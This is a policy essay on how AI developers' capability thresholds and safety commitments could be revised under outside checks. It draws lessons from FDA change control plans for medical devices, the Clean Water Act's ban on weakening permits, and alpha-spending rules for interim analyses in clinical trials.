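According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the number of AI devices with FDA authorization grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 authorizations in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) included a plan for future changes. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where makers can often test a new version on stored images.

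The low share may partly reflect timing, since the final guidance appeared only in December of that year. A plan also takes work to prepare, and a maker that expects few software changes may prefer to submit each one separately. Other countries may follow the American example. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized principles for such plans.

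The public sees much less of a plan than the FDA does. The agency recommends that a device's published summary describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance each update must reach and how users will learn of updates. Makers may leave out trade secrets. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says the August 2025 edition of the guidance asks for a "high-level" description, which might not include the exact acceptance criteria. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an October 2025 article, argues that the public description should be detailed enough to make safety and effectiveness transparent, and that makers should document every change so others can trace it.

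Even the basic summaries often leave out patient demographics. Of the 168 devices from 2024, only 77 had summaries that reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data, and only 26 of those reported race or ethnicity. Without these figures, outsiders will struggle to tell whether an update has made a device worse for a particular group.

After the FDA authorizes a plan, it has limited information about how the maker carries it out. The maker runs the tests, decides whether each update has passed and keeps the records. If the maker later applies for a different change, it should summarize the updates it has made, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The agency therefore relies on the maker to apply the approved criteria honestly. It does recommend that makers monitor their devices in use, and Ballard Spahr says they should prepare plans for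 returning to an earlier version.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

A change control plan depends on a defined intended use. The FDA can approve the retraining of an alarm because the alarm's purpose is defined, and any other use falls outside the plan. In the intensive care example, an unexpected ability to predict emergencies was enough to require a new submission. A general-purpose model has no such defined use, and each new one may gain many abilities that its developer did not plan, so most new models would fall outside a plan written this way.

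The FDA also needs to be able to measure performance. In the Fibresolve study, surgical tissue samples were available for 94.7% of the patients, so doctors had strong evidence of who had the disease. Nobody can check in the same way whether a model would help a terrorist build a weapon, because the conclusive evidence would be a terrorist building one with its help, which the safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers have to use substitutes such as question sets and simulated tasks, and experts can disagree about how much these reveal.

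The agency has run into both problems with medical devices based on generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on these devices, which the FDA (2026) said may bring risks that earlier AI devices did not. Until then it had set out no comprehensive approach to them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper is a request for comments, with 26 questions, and is not guidance, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026).

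The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the FDA thinks these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. The agency is therefore considering assessing their competence in a way modelled on the training of doctors, who also can't be examined on every possible case. The law firm Katten describes two steps, benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

Many of these devices will run on a general-purpose model from another company, which makes it harder for the device maker and the FDA to know how the product works. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could file information about it with the agency. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. Katten adds that the underlying model may need monitoring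 after release, as well as the device.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, asks the FDA to test how well a device performs defined tasks instead of judging its general competence. It also warns that sharp lines between risk categories would lead makers to design their products to fit the categories rather than to address the risk. The federation's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the warning also applies to capability thresholds. RAPS reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, so the agency is unlikely to settle these questions soon.

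General-purpose models also lack an equivalent of the FDA's power to refuse, but for legal rather than technical reasons. A device maker can't sell its product until the FDA agrees, whereas no authority in California or New York can block a change to an AI company's framework. If the FDA finds problems in a plan for future changes and the maker doesn't resolve them, it can still authorize the device once the maker withdraws the plan. This makes external sign-off easier to use, because refusing a risky plan doesn't keep a useful device from patients.

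An outside body with this power could use the same method on a smaller part of an AI company's framework, the tests the company uses to measure a threshold. Anthropic took specific tests out of its policy in 2024 partly because they changed too often for its board to approve each one. Under a change control plan, the outside body would instead approve the conditions for replacing a test. For example, a new biology test might have to flag every earlier model that the old test had flagged. The company could then update its tests as often as it liked, but it would need the outside body's approval to switch to one that missed any of those models.

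## The Clean Water Act's ban on weaker permits, and partial ratchets in AI

The FDA's change control plans set out in advance which changes a device maker may make and how it must test them. US water law instead restricts the direction of change. Since 1987, section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act has barred regulators from weakening many of the limits in a pollution permit when they renew it. This ratchet, known as the anti-backsliding rule, has listed exceptions.

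A factory or sewage plant that discharges into a US river needs a permit, which limits how much of each pollutant it may release. State agencies issue most permits under federal supervision. Under the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, a permit lasts at most five years. At renewal, the agency reviews every condition using data from the previous permit period, according to *Spillovers and State Politics* (2025), a study of why some permits are stricter than others.

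The state agency must notify the public, offer a hearing and send the proposed permit to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If EPA objects in writing within 90 days, the state can't issue the permit, and EPA may issue its own version if the state doesn't resolve the objection. The discharger can ask for a weaker limit but doesn't help decide whether to grant it. This supervision has gaps. EPA can waive its review, and some states have let plants keep running on expired permits, which postpones any stricter limits.

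### What the ban covers

A permit can contain two kinds of limit. Technology-based limits reflect what available treatment can achieve, and water-quality-based limits reflect what the river can absorb. The ban works differently for each:

- **Technology.** Where no national guidelines exist for an industry, permit writers set limits by their own judgment. If later guidelines turn out to be laxer, the regulator can't use them as a reason to weaken the earlier limit.
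- **Water quality and other state standards.** Whether the regulator can weaken these limits depends mainly on the river. If the river meets its standards, the change must fit the state's policy against degrading clean water. If it doesn't, the old limit must have come from a pollution budget for the river, and the river must still be sure to reach its standards under the weaker limit.

Suppose a permit writer limits a factory to 20 milligrams per litre of some pollutant, and a new national guideline later allows 30. A factory that opens after that may get a limit of 30, but the first factory's limit generally stays at 20.

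Section 402(o) also lists exceptions that allow a regulator to weaken a limit. EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers’ Manual* (2010), a guide to the national permit programme, explains how they apply.

| Ground | What must be true | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the plant | Substantial alterations since the last permit justify a weaker limit | None beyond the general floor |
| New information | It was not available when the regulator issued the permit, and would have justified a weaker limit then | Revised regulations, guidance and test methods don't count |
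| Mistakes | The regulator made a technical mistake or misread the law | Doesn't apply to water-quality limits |
| Events beyond the discharger's control | They make a weaker limit necessary, and there is no reasonable remedy | EPA gives natural disasters as an example |
| Special modifications | The discharger has obtained one under certain other sections of the Act | Doesn't apply to water-quality limits |
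| Failure despite proper effort | The plant installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still missed the limit | The new limit can be no weaker than what the plant actually achieved |

The ground for weakening a permit that is most relevant to AI thresholds is new information. A regulator can't use it merely because it has changed its mind about how strict to be. For water-quality limits, the total amount of pollution entering the river must also fall. A plant can't use this ground to take over the share of another plant that has closed for business reasons or has cut its pollution to comply with the law.

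Even when an exception applies, the new limit can't be weaker than the national guidelines in force at renewal, and it can't cause the river to violate its water quality standards. OpenAI's competitor clause also has a floor, but it is set at the rival's level of safeguards, so it drops whenever those safeguards weaken. The Act's floor depends on the river, and none of its exceptions is based on what competitors discharge.

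### Two requests for weaker limits

EPA's manual gives the example of a factory whose permit limits suspended solids, the fine particles in its waste water, to 60 mg/L. The factory discharges 100 mg/L and asks for a limit of 100, which the national guidelines would allow. The river already contains too many solids, but new modelling shows that it would meet its standards if the factory discharged 75 mg/L.

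The regulator has to refuse 100 but may allow 75. The old limit came from a pollution budget for the river, and the modelling gives assurance that the river will reach its standards at 75, but not at 100. The factory must still cut its discharge by a quarter, though the old limit would have required a cut of 40%. It gets this relief because of the modelling, and its failure to meet the old limit would not have been enough.

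In another of EPA's examples, a state relaxes its treatment standard for faecal bacteria, and a sewage plant that has been violating its permit asks for a limit based on the new standard. EPA says the plant can't have one, because the river has too many bacteria, the old limit did not come from a pollution budget, and a revised regulation does not count as new information. The plant must still meet the old limit, even though the state no longer considers it necessary for treatment plants in general.

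A rule this strict protects well against rationalization. The sewage plant can't get a weaker limit by persuading the state to rewrite the standard, which is roughly how AI companies change their own limits. But the rule also holds the plant to its old limit when the state relaxed the standard for good reasons.

### When the first limit is wrong

The exception for mistakes does not cover water-quality limits, so a limit set too strictly by mistake can be hard to loosen. Suppose a permit writer misreads a river's flow and sets a limit of 10 mg/L, when the correct flow would have led to 20. The correct flow was already on file, so it does not count as new information. Even if everyone agrees that 10 was an error, the plant can get a limit of 20 only if the river's condition allows it.

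The law article *Antibacksliding* warns that dischargers may unknowingly agree to limits that they can't reasonably attain and that regulators may not relax. It advises dischargers to examine proposed limits carefully before accepting them. A discharger that follows this advice will fight harder over its first permit, so the ban may make the initial limits weaker. AI companies would probably react the same way. Zhu found that companies often weakened their early commitments. If they had known they could never do so, they might have promised less at first.

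The ban also preserves limits that were too lax from the start, unless a regulator chooses to tighten them. *Spillovers and State Politics* compares limits on organic pollution at 1,382 large facilities in 2005, when the average was 26.2 mg/L. Limits were about 2.9 mg/L looser for plants on rivers that cross state lines, where people in other states bear some of the harm. They were also about 1.4 mg/L looser for every additional ten percent of local residents living in poverty. A ratchet can't correct such biases, because it only stops limits from getting looser.

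### Whether the ban punishes early effort

Plants that do better than their permits require face a different risk. Suppose a plant with a limit of 20 mg/L tries a new process and cuts its discharge to 8 mg/L. At renewal, the regulator uses the data to set a new limit of 10. Then the process becomes more expensive, and the plant would like a limit of 15. The regulator chose to tighten the limit, but the ban makes that choice very hard to reverse. A manager who expects this may decide not to try the new process.

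The Water Research Foundation's *Regulatory Permitting and Optimization Strategies* (2022), a fact sheet for treatment plants, warns that better performance can bring stricter technology-based limits. It lists anti-backsliding among the disincentives that permits for nutrients, mainly nitrogen and phosphorus, should avoid. The remedies the Foundation suggests include a "safe harbor" programme, in which a plant can test new methods with less regulatory risk, and letting plants temporarily use spare capacity for extra treatment without triggering lower limits. EPA's *Compendium of NPDES Nutrient Permitting Approaches* (2022) includes performance-based approaches among the ways states set nutrient limits, with Alabama as an example.

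Minnesota has gone further with a 2016 law under which a wastewater plant can install biological treatment that removes nutrients and voluntarily accept a nitrogen limit. In return, the state will not tighten the plant's nitrogen and phosphorus limits for 20 years or the expected life of the equipment, whichever is shorter, according to the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Regulatory certainty for nutrient removal in wastewater treatment* (2025). The law also covers municipal plants that already had nitrogen removal in July 2016, according to the text from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes (2017).

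This removes the penalty for early effort, but for twenty years, or four full permit terms, the state cannot tighten these limits if nitrogen turns out to be more harmful than it thought. Minnesota intends to adopt a nitrate standard to protect aquatic life, and plants in the scheme will be exempt from stricter limits under it until their guarantee ends. For AI, even a two-year guarantee would cover several generations of models.

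There is little evidence on how much the ban discourages effort. Horowitz (2001), in *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution*, examined monthly discharges of organic pollution from 1992 to 1999, when the ban was in force. Plants with a limit of 30 mg/L often discharged about 6 mg/L. Part of the gap is a safety margin, because discharges vary unpredictably and a plant that averaged 30 mg/L would often violate its permit. But Horowitz estimated that even without this variation, plants would discharge only about 60% of what their permits allowed, and thought the main reason was pressure from local communities.

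If the ban strongly discouraged good performance, we would expect to see less of it. However, Horowitz based the main analysis on 764 plants whose discharges showed no structural change, such as one caused by new equipment. The ban is most likely to discourage that kind of investment, so the study can't rule out the effect. The study was also about organic pollution, whereas the utilities' current complaints are mostly about nutrients.

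Other research suggests that the prospect of stricter permits can encourage effort. Chakraborti (2016), in *Do plants' emissions respond to ambient environmental quality?*, found that when past water quality downstream fell by 1%, plants reduced their pollution by 0.35%. One possible reason is that they wanted to avoid the stricter permits that dirtier water might bring. That concern would be reasonable, because a study of permits for 100 plants in Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania linked dirtier water to stricter limits. Chakraborti and McConnell (2012), in *Does Ambient Water Quality Affect the Stringency of Regulations?*, estimated that a fall of 1 mg/L in dissolved oxygen, a measure of water quality, lowered the permitted level of organic pollution by 5 mg/L.

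None of these studies isolates the effect of section 402(o), and *Spillovers and State Politics* notes that researchers have paid little attention to permit limits in general. Still, the studies suggest how to design a ratchet. If a regulator tightens limits because the river is getting worse, a plant can help to avoid this by polluting less, whereas tightening them because the plant has done well gives it a reason to pollute more. An AI regulator would therefore do better to tighten requirements in response to incidents or new evidence of danger than to make every voluntary safeguard compulsory.

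### Anthropic's partial ratchets

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains several promises that work partly like the Act's ban. The firmest promise covers Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic may change the details of these protections, but it promises to keep "equally or more robust measures over time" and to publish updates in its Risk Reports.

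| Promise | What Anthropic may still do | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ASL-3 protections equally or more robust | Replace one measure with another | Anthropic |
| "Strive to avoid" making a Roadmap goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it | Weaken the goal for other reasons, or for this one if striving fails | Anthropic, which must discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports |
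| Keep the safeguards described in a Risk Report | Change them if it reports noteworthy changes, while making a "strong attempt" not to increase risk significantly | Anthropic |
| Make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard, if it could do so at similar or lower cost | Continue without delaying its models | Anthropic |

The first promise sets a fixed baseline for one safeguard, the classifiers, which must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. This prevents gradual decline, as does the FDA's comparison with the original device. The promise lists no exceptions, so on paper it is stricter than the Act. But Anthropic's board can delete it, whereas a water regulator can't repeal section 402(o). The lack of exceptions may make deletion more likely, since a company that finds that a safeguard is useless has no other way to reduce its protections.

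The promise about Roadmap goals deals with the same problem as the Act's exception for dischargers that miss a limit despite proper effort. But the Act accepts inability as a reason to weaken the limit, under certain conditions. The discharger must have installed the right equipment and run it properly, and the limit can be relaxed only to the level the plant actually achieved.

Anthropic could borrow these conditions. Suppose it set a goal of finding 90% of the jailbreaks that outsiders could find, made a serious effort and reached 80%. It could then lower the goal to 80% after an outside reviewer had confirmed the effort, but it could not drop the goal or lower it to 50%. This would be less demanding than an absolute ban on lowering goals, and much easier to enforce than a promise to try.

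The Act's grounds for change would have been harder for some of Anthropic's past amendments to meet. When the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, its arguments did not depend on new information, so the change would probably have failed that condition. The company could hardly have claimed that events forced it to drop its promise to pause, since the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Its decision to stop requiring ASL-3 for autonomous replication might have passed if it had shown what it had learned since writing the first policy.

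A strict ratchet could also discourage companies from taking precautions. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections before it had determined that Claude Opus 4 needed them. A company that must keep every safeguard it adopts has less reason to adopt one before it is known to be needed. A safe harbour would help if it let the company try a safeguard for, say, six months and then withdraw it, as long as the older protections stayed in place throughout.

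Anthropic's policy also limits what its ratchet covers. Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe its present protections, but for more capable future models it considers lists of specific controls "overly rigid" and prefers to focus on the argument a developer should make about the risk. A promise never to weaken that argument would be hard to apply, because two arguments can rest on different evidence without either being stronger in every respect.

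### When a limit changes in kind

A limit of 75 mg/L is clearly weaker than one of 60 mg/L, but the Act's ban on weaker permits is harder to apply when a regulator replaces one kind of requirement with another or removes a requirement that has no number.

The Oregon Court of Appeals decided such a case on 29 April 2026. The state's Department of Environmental Quality had renewed a permit but dropped a clause that forbade the discharger to cause or contribute to violations of water quality standards in the river. Northwest Environmental Advocates argued that removing the clause was illegal backsliding. Melissa Thorme, a lawyer who represents dischargers, reports on LexBlog that the court disagreed because the clause was an open-ended duty concerning the river, not a limit on the discharge itself. The permit still had enforceable limits on the discharge, including on nutrients, so in the court's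 view no limit had become weaker.

The court had support from a 2025 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Act does not authorize clauses of this kind, so Oregon may have had little choice. But the permit lost a general protection against harm that its specific limits failed to prevent. The ratchet did not stop this because it only compares one limit with another.

EPA's manual addresses another change in the kind of limit by considering the purpose of both the old and new limits. A plant has a permit that limits the toxicity of its whole discharge. It finds that a single chemical is responsible and asks for a limit on that chemical instead. EPA says the state may be able to agree if the plant has enough data to show that the river will still meet both its general standard against toxic pollution and its specific standard for the chemical. EPA adds that the permit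 writer might keep the toxicity monitoring in case something else in the discharge is also toxic.

AI companies often change thresholds in kind, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research, and they have no agreed standard like the river's to go back to. Suppose a company's threshold for biological weapons is a score of 60% on a written exam. It wants to replace the exam with a practical test, in which a model reaches the threshold if novices using it complete at least 3 of 10 laboratory tasks. It has results for three models:

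| Model | Written exam | Laboratory tasks | Reaches the old threshold? | Reaches the new threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 1 of 10 | Yes | No |
| Q | 75% | 5 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| R | 50% | 4 of 10 | No | Yes |

Each threshold covers two models. If the ratchet forbids any change that drops a model already covered, the company can't switch from the exam to the practical test, because P would no longer be covered. If it had started with the practical test, it couldn't have switched to the exam, because R would no longer have been covered. The ratchet therefore keeps whichever threshold came first in place, even if the other is a much better guide to danger.

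To decide which threshold is stricter, the company needs a scale for comparing P with R. One option is the yearly chance that a model without the stronger safeguards leads to a serious attack. If experts put this at 1 in 100,000 for P and 20 in 100,000 for R, the practical test is stricter on this scale because it applies to the more dangerous model. If they instead think P's textbook knowledge is worth more to an attacker and put its risk at 30 in 100,000, the same change loosens the threshold.

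A common scale therefore makes the ratchet workable, but applying it depends on estimates, and a company could rationalize the ones that suit it. Someone outside the company would have to make or at least approve those estimates, as the state and EPA do with river modelling.

The company could put off needing a scale by keeping both thresholds for a time and applying the stronger safeguards to any model that reaches either. All three models would then get them, so the change would be a tightening on any scale. But P may get safeguards it doesn't need, and each revision would add another threshold. To drop the written exam later, the company could use a version of the Act's new-information ground. It would have to show an outside body, using evidence unavailable when it set the exam threshold, that models like P give novices no meaningful help.

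## How clinical trials let the schedule change without inflating false positives

In clinical trials, statisticians can calculate how well a revision rule protects against false positives, whereas nobody can calculate how much rationalization the Clean Water Act's ban prevents. Researchers plan when to check a trial's results and often have to change the plan while the trial is running. A rule from 1983 lets them do so while keeping the risk of a false positive at a known level.

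In a typical trial, researchers assign patients at random to a new drug or a placebo and compare the two groups. Even if the drug does nothing, the groups will differ a little by luck. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug is useless. By convention, researchers conclude that the drug works only if the p-value is below 5%, so a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing.

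If a drug saves lives, running its trial to the planned end means more deaths in the placebo group. Most large trials therefore include interim analyses, or "looks", at which the researchers may stop early. But each look gives a useless drug another chance to pass by luck. *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials* (Proschan, Lan and Wittes, 2006) puts the chance of a false positive at 14.2% for five evenly spaced looks, each at the 5% level, and at 19.3% for ten. The chance approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

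Five looks at the data, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a combined chance below 25%, partly because each look includes the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. When the looks are very unevenly spaced, the results agree less, and the chance can reach 22.6%. Even an honest researcher who analyzes the data correctly every time will get too many false positives by checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result.

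### Fixed schedules

The early solutions set a stricter standard at each look. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same standard every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 to make it extremely strict at first and relax it towards the end. Zhang, in *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, gives the p-values that a result must reach in a trial with five looks:

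| Method | First look | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| O'Brien and Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0084 | 0.023 | 0.041 |

Pocock's method and O'Brien and Fleming's both keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Pocock's makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that ends with a p-value of 0.03 has failed, which is hard to explain to doctors who are used to 0.05. It also needs about 23% more patients than a trial without interim looks to have the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while O'Brien and Fleming's needs only 3% more.

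Both methods require researchers to fix the number of looks in advance and to space them evenly by the amount of data collected. These requirements proved awkward in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, an American study that gave 3,837 heart attack patients either propranolol or a placebo and compared deaths. Its monitoring board planned seven meetings and used O'Brien and Fleming's limits. At the fifth meeting the result came close to the limit, and at the sixth it was 2.82 standard errors from zero, past the limit of 2.23. The board stopped the trial almost a year early.

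Critics then pointed out that the board had met according to the calendar rather than after equal numbers of deaths. DeMets and Lan (1994) recall in *Interim Analysis* that people also asked what would have happened if the board had met between the fifth and sixth meetings, or again a month after the sixth. The published limits didn't cover either case. Simulations suggested that the uneven spacing had probably done little harm, but researchers still needed a method that allowed for extra meetings.

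### A budget for false positives

*Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) gives a way to change the schedule of interim analyses while keeping the overall false positive rate at 5%. Before the trial, researchers choose a spending function, α(t), which sets how much of that 5% may be used by the time the trial has collected a share t of its planned information. In a trial that counts deaths, t is roughly the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. The function starts at 0 and reaches 5% when t is 1.

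One such function closely reproduces O'Brien and Fleming's limits:

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula treats the accumulating evidence on a useless drug as a random walk that starts at zero and has a standard deviation of √t at time t. The drug passes if the walk ever reaches a line at 1.96. After reaching the line, the walk is as likely to be above it as below it at any later time. The chance that the walk has reached the line by time t is therefore twice the chance that it is above the line at time t, and the chance that it is above the line is 1 − Φ(1.96/√t).

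| Share of information, t | 1.96/√t | Error spent so far, α(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.92 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.0056 |
| 0.75 | 2.26 | 0.0236 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.05 |

More than half the budget is left for the last quarter of the trial. (This version counts only results in the drug's favour. A trial that tests for benefit and harm equally would spend 2.5% in each direction, and 2.24 would replace 1.96.)

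At each look, the statistician works out how much chance of a false positive the function has released since the previous look. The statistician then sets the limit so that a useless drug has exactly that chance of passing for the first time at this look. The calculation uses only the times of the current and past looks, so the researchers don't have to know when or how often they will look again.

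Suppose a trial plans one look at the halfway point and one at the end, and the monitoring board later decides to add a look at three quarters. The p-value needed to pass changes as follows:

| Look | Original plan | With the added look |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| t = 0.75 | No look | 0.022 |
| t = 1 | 0.048 | 0.043 |
| Overall chance of a false positive | 5% | 5% |

The trial makes up for the extra look with a slightly stricter limit at the end. If the board had instead applied the final limit of 0.048 at both the three-quarter point and the end, the overall chance of a false positive would have risen to about 7%.

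Researchers still use the method. The trial protocol *Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy*, which covers preventing new stomach tumours after cancer surgery, specifies one interim analysis after half the expected events, with a limit of 0.003, and a final analysis with a limit of 0.049. If the number of events at either analysis differs from the plan, the statisticians will recalculate the limits from the same function.

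The function itself has to stay fixed. Lan and DeMets also give a function whose limits resemble Pocock's, and it spends 62% of the budget, or 3.1%, by the halfway point. If the first look comes then and the p-value is 0.02, the trial can stop under this function but not under the O'Brien-Fleming type, which has spent only 0.56%. Researchers who chose between the two after seeing the result could pick the one that let the drug pass. Lan and DeMets therefore say that researchers should choose the function before anyone monitors the data.

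### When the timing depends on the results

The guarantee also requires the times of the looks to be independent of the observed effect, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out. This condition is easier to break, because a board that sees a result just short of the limit may want to meet again soon.

Proschan and colleagues summarize two studies of how much this matters. In 1989, Lan and DeMets simulated a board that doubled the number of remaining looks whenever a result came within 20% of the limit, and the false-positive rate hardly changed. In 1992, Proschan, Follmann and Waclawiw modeled a researcher acting in bad faith, who used the results so far to time the next look for the best chance of passing. Even then, the false-positive rate rose by no more than about a tenth, which would turn 5% into 5.5%.

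That reassurance applies to the commonly used functions. According to DeMets and Lan, the 1992 study also showed that someone could double the error rate by deliberately abusing a badly chosen one. The danger comes from functions that rise steeply just after a look, because a researcher who narrowly misses the limit can look again almost immediately with a large new allowance. A smooth function adds very little allowance in a short time, so researchers gain little by choosing when to look. The choice of function can therefore limit the damage when people break the rule's condition.

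Changing the size of a trial is more dangerous than changing the times of its interim analyses. Suppose researchers see a disappointing effect halfway through, recruit more patients in response, and analyse the data as if they had planned the larger number from the start. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive can then reach about 11%.

One remedy is to give each half of the trial the weight it had in the original plan, whatever its final size. This prevents cheating by restoring the 5% false positive rate, but it can also discount the best evidence in the trial. If the first half shows no effect and the second half shows an effect of 2.5 standard errors, the combined result is 2.5/√2, or about 1.77, which falls short of the 1.96 needed for significance even if the second half had a million patients.

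Researchers can avoid this problem by revising the sample size using data that don't reveal whether the drug works. Proschan and colleagues describe a trial whose planners expected 25% of the placebo group to have an event such as a heart attack, and hoped the drug would cut this by a fifth. The plan called for 1,464 patients per group. After about 1,000 patients, 32.1% of patients in the two groups combined had had an event. Events were more common than expected, so 882 patients per group would be enough. The researchers could make this change without knowing which group was doing better, and simulations and theory suggest that such revisions leave the false-positive rate almost unchanged.

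### The data monitoring committee

In many large trials, a data monitoring committee reviews the comparison between the groups. Its members are usually doctors, statisticians and other specialists. They see which patients received the drug and advise the company running the trial to continue, change or stop it. The company sets up the committee, but the members are independent of the company, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA releases guidance on data monitoring committees for clinical trial management* (2024). US rules require such committees only for certain emergency trials, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* (2024), but their use has grown.

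A trial's data monitoring committee only gives advice, so it formally has no more power than Anthropic's trustees have over policy amendments. It protects the trial mainly because the company doesn't see the interim comparison between the treatment and control groups. Without those results, the company can't request an extra analysis just when the drug looks effective, or enlarge the trial because the effect looks weak.

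This secrecy extends to indirect clues. GMP News' *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* describes a trial whose recruitment target increases after an interim analysis. Hospitals that learned the new target might work out how large the effect had been, so the company could tell them only that the trial had not yet recruited enough patients.

The committee also weighs considerations that the formula leaves out. In the heart attack trial, its members debated at length before stopping, because ending early would leave open whether taking propranolol for five years or more helped patients. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the committee reviewed data at unscheduled times, which the spending function allowed. The trial ended after less than 10% of the expected events had occurred, because drugs meant to correct irregular heartbeats were doing unexpected harm.

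A committee may stop a trial for safety before the result reaches any limit, though the researchers can't then claim that the drug works. It may also continue after the result passes the limit, which makes a false positive less likely. The spending function therefore restricts only the decision that could wrongly benefit the company, and leaves the committee free to be more cautious. A revision rule for AI thresholds could do the same by letting a company tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only under conditions fixed in advance.

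### What carries over to AI thresholds

An AI company faces the problem of repeated looks whenever it retests a model that has come close to a threshold. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each independent round of testing has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the company stops at the first reassuring result, the model has a 23% chance of being cleared within five rounds.

The company could instead cap the total chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model at 5% across all rounds and fix a rule for dividing that 5% among them. For instance, each round might use half of what remains, allowing a 2.5% chance of error in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and so on. The company could then add rounds whenever it liked without exceeding 5%, even if the results of different rounds were related, but a model would have to meet a stricter standard in each new round.

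The spending function lets a trial's schedule change while the overall false positive limit stays at 5%, and a good rule for revising AI thresholds might also hold a limit constant. The closest equivalent in AI is the risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues want developers to state before training. A company could revise its capability thresholds and safeguards as knowledge improved, provided that the total risk stayed within the tolerance. Someone must still choose the tolerance, which can't be derived mathematically, just as the 5% in clinical trials is a convention.

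The separation between those who see the results and those who gain from them is harder to copy. AI developers test their models throughout training to improve them, so they can't know as little about the results as a drug company does during a large trial. Drug companies have the same difficulty in early research, and RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes* reports the industry's argument that in exploratory trials the company's own team must have access to the data throughout. An AI company could still let an outside evaluator run the decisive tests on questions its staff have never seen, and withhold the scores until any pending change to the threshold was final. It could also base changes on evidence that doesn't indicate whether its own next model will pass, much as a trial can use the overall rate of heart attacks.

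The exact guarantee does not carry over to AI testing, because it depends on knowing how chance affects the results. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that these methods typically assume that the results at successive looks follow a normal distribution with known correlations. Random assignment and large numbers of patients make this assumption reasonable in a trial. Nobody knows how often a set of biology questions fails to detect a dangerous model, so no company could currently defend the 5% in the retesting example. Chance is probably not the main source of error either. If the questions measure the wrong skill, or the testers don't get the model's best performance, every round will be wrong in the same way.

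A trial also needs a single agreed outcome. DeMets and Lan make this a condition for any interim analysis. In the heart attack trial, the outcome was death. AI companies often revise the outcome. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research three times between February and July 2026, and each time changed what it would have to measure. No one can use a spending function to calculate how much error such a change adds, because the old and new wordings require different measurements.

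Finally, a trial's error budget only has to last until the trial ends, but AI developers keep releasing models. If a company accepted a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each dangerous model and tested twenty such models independently, it would have a 64% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. A company-wide budget would have to cover an unknown number of future models, and the share left for each would shrink as the models became more capable.
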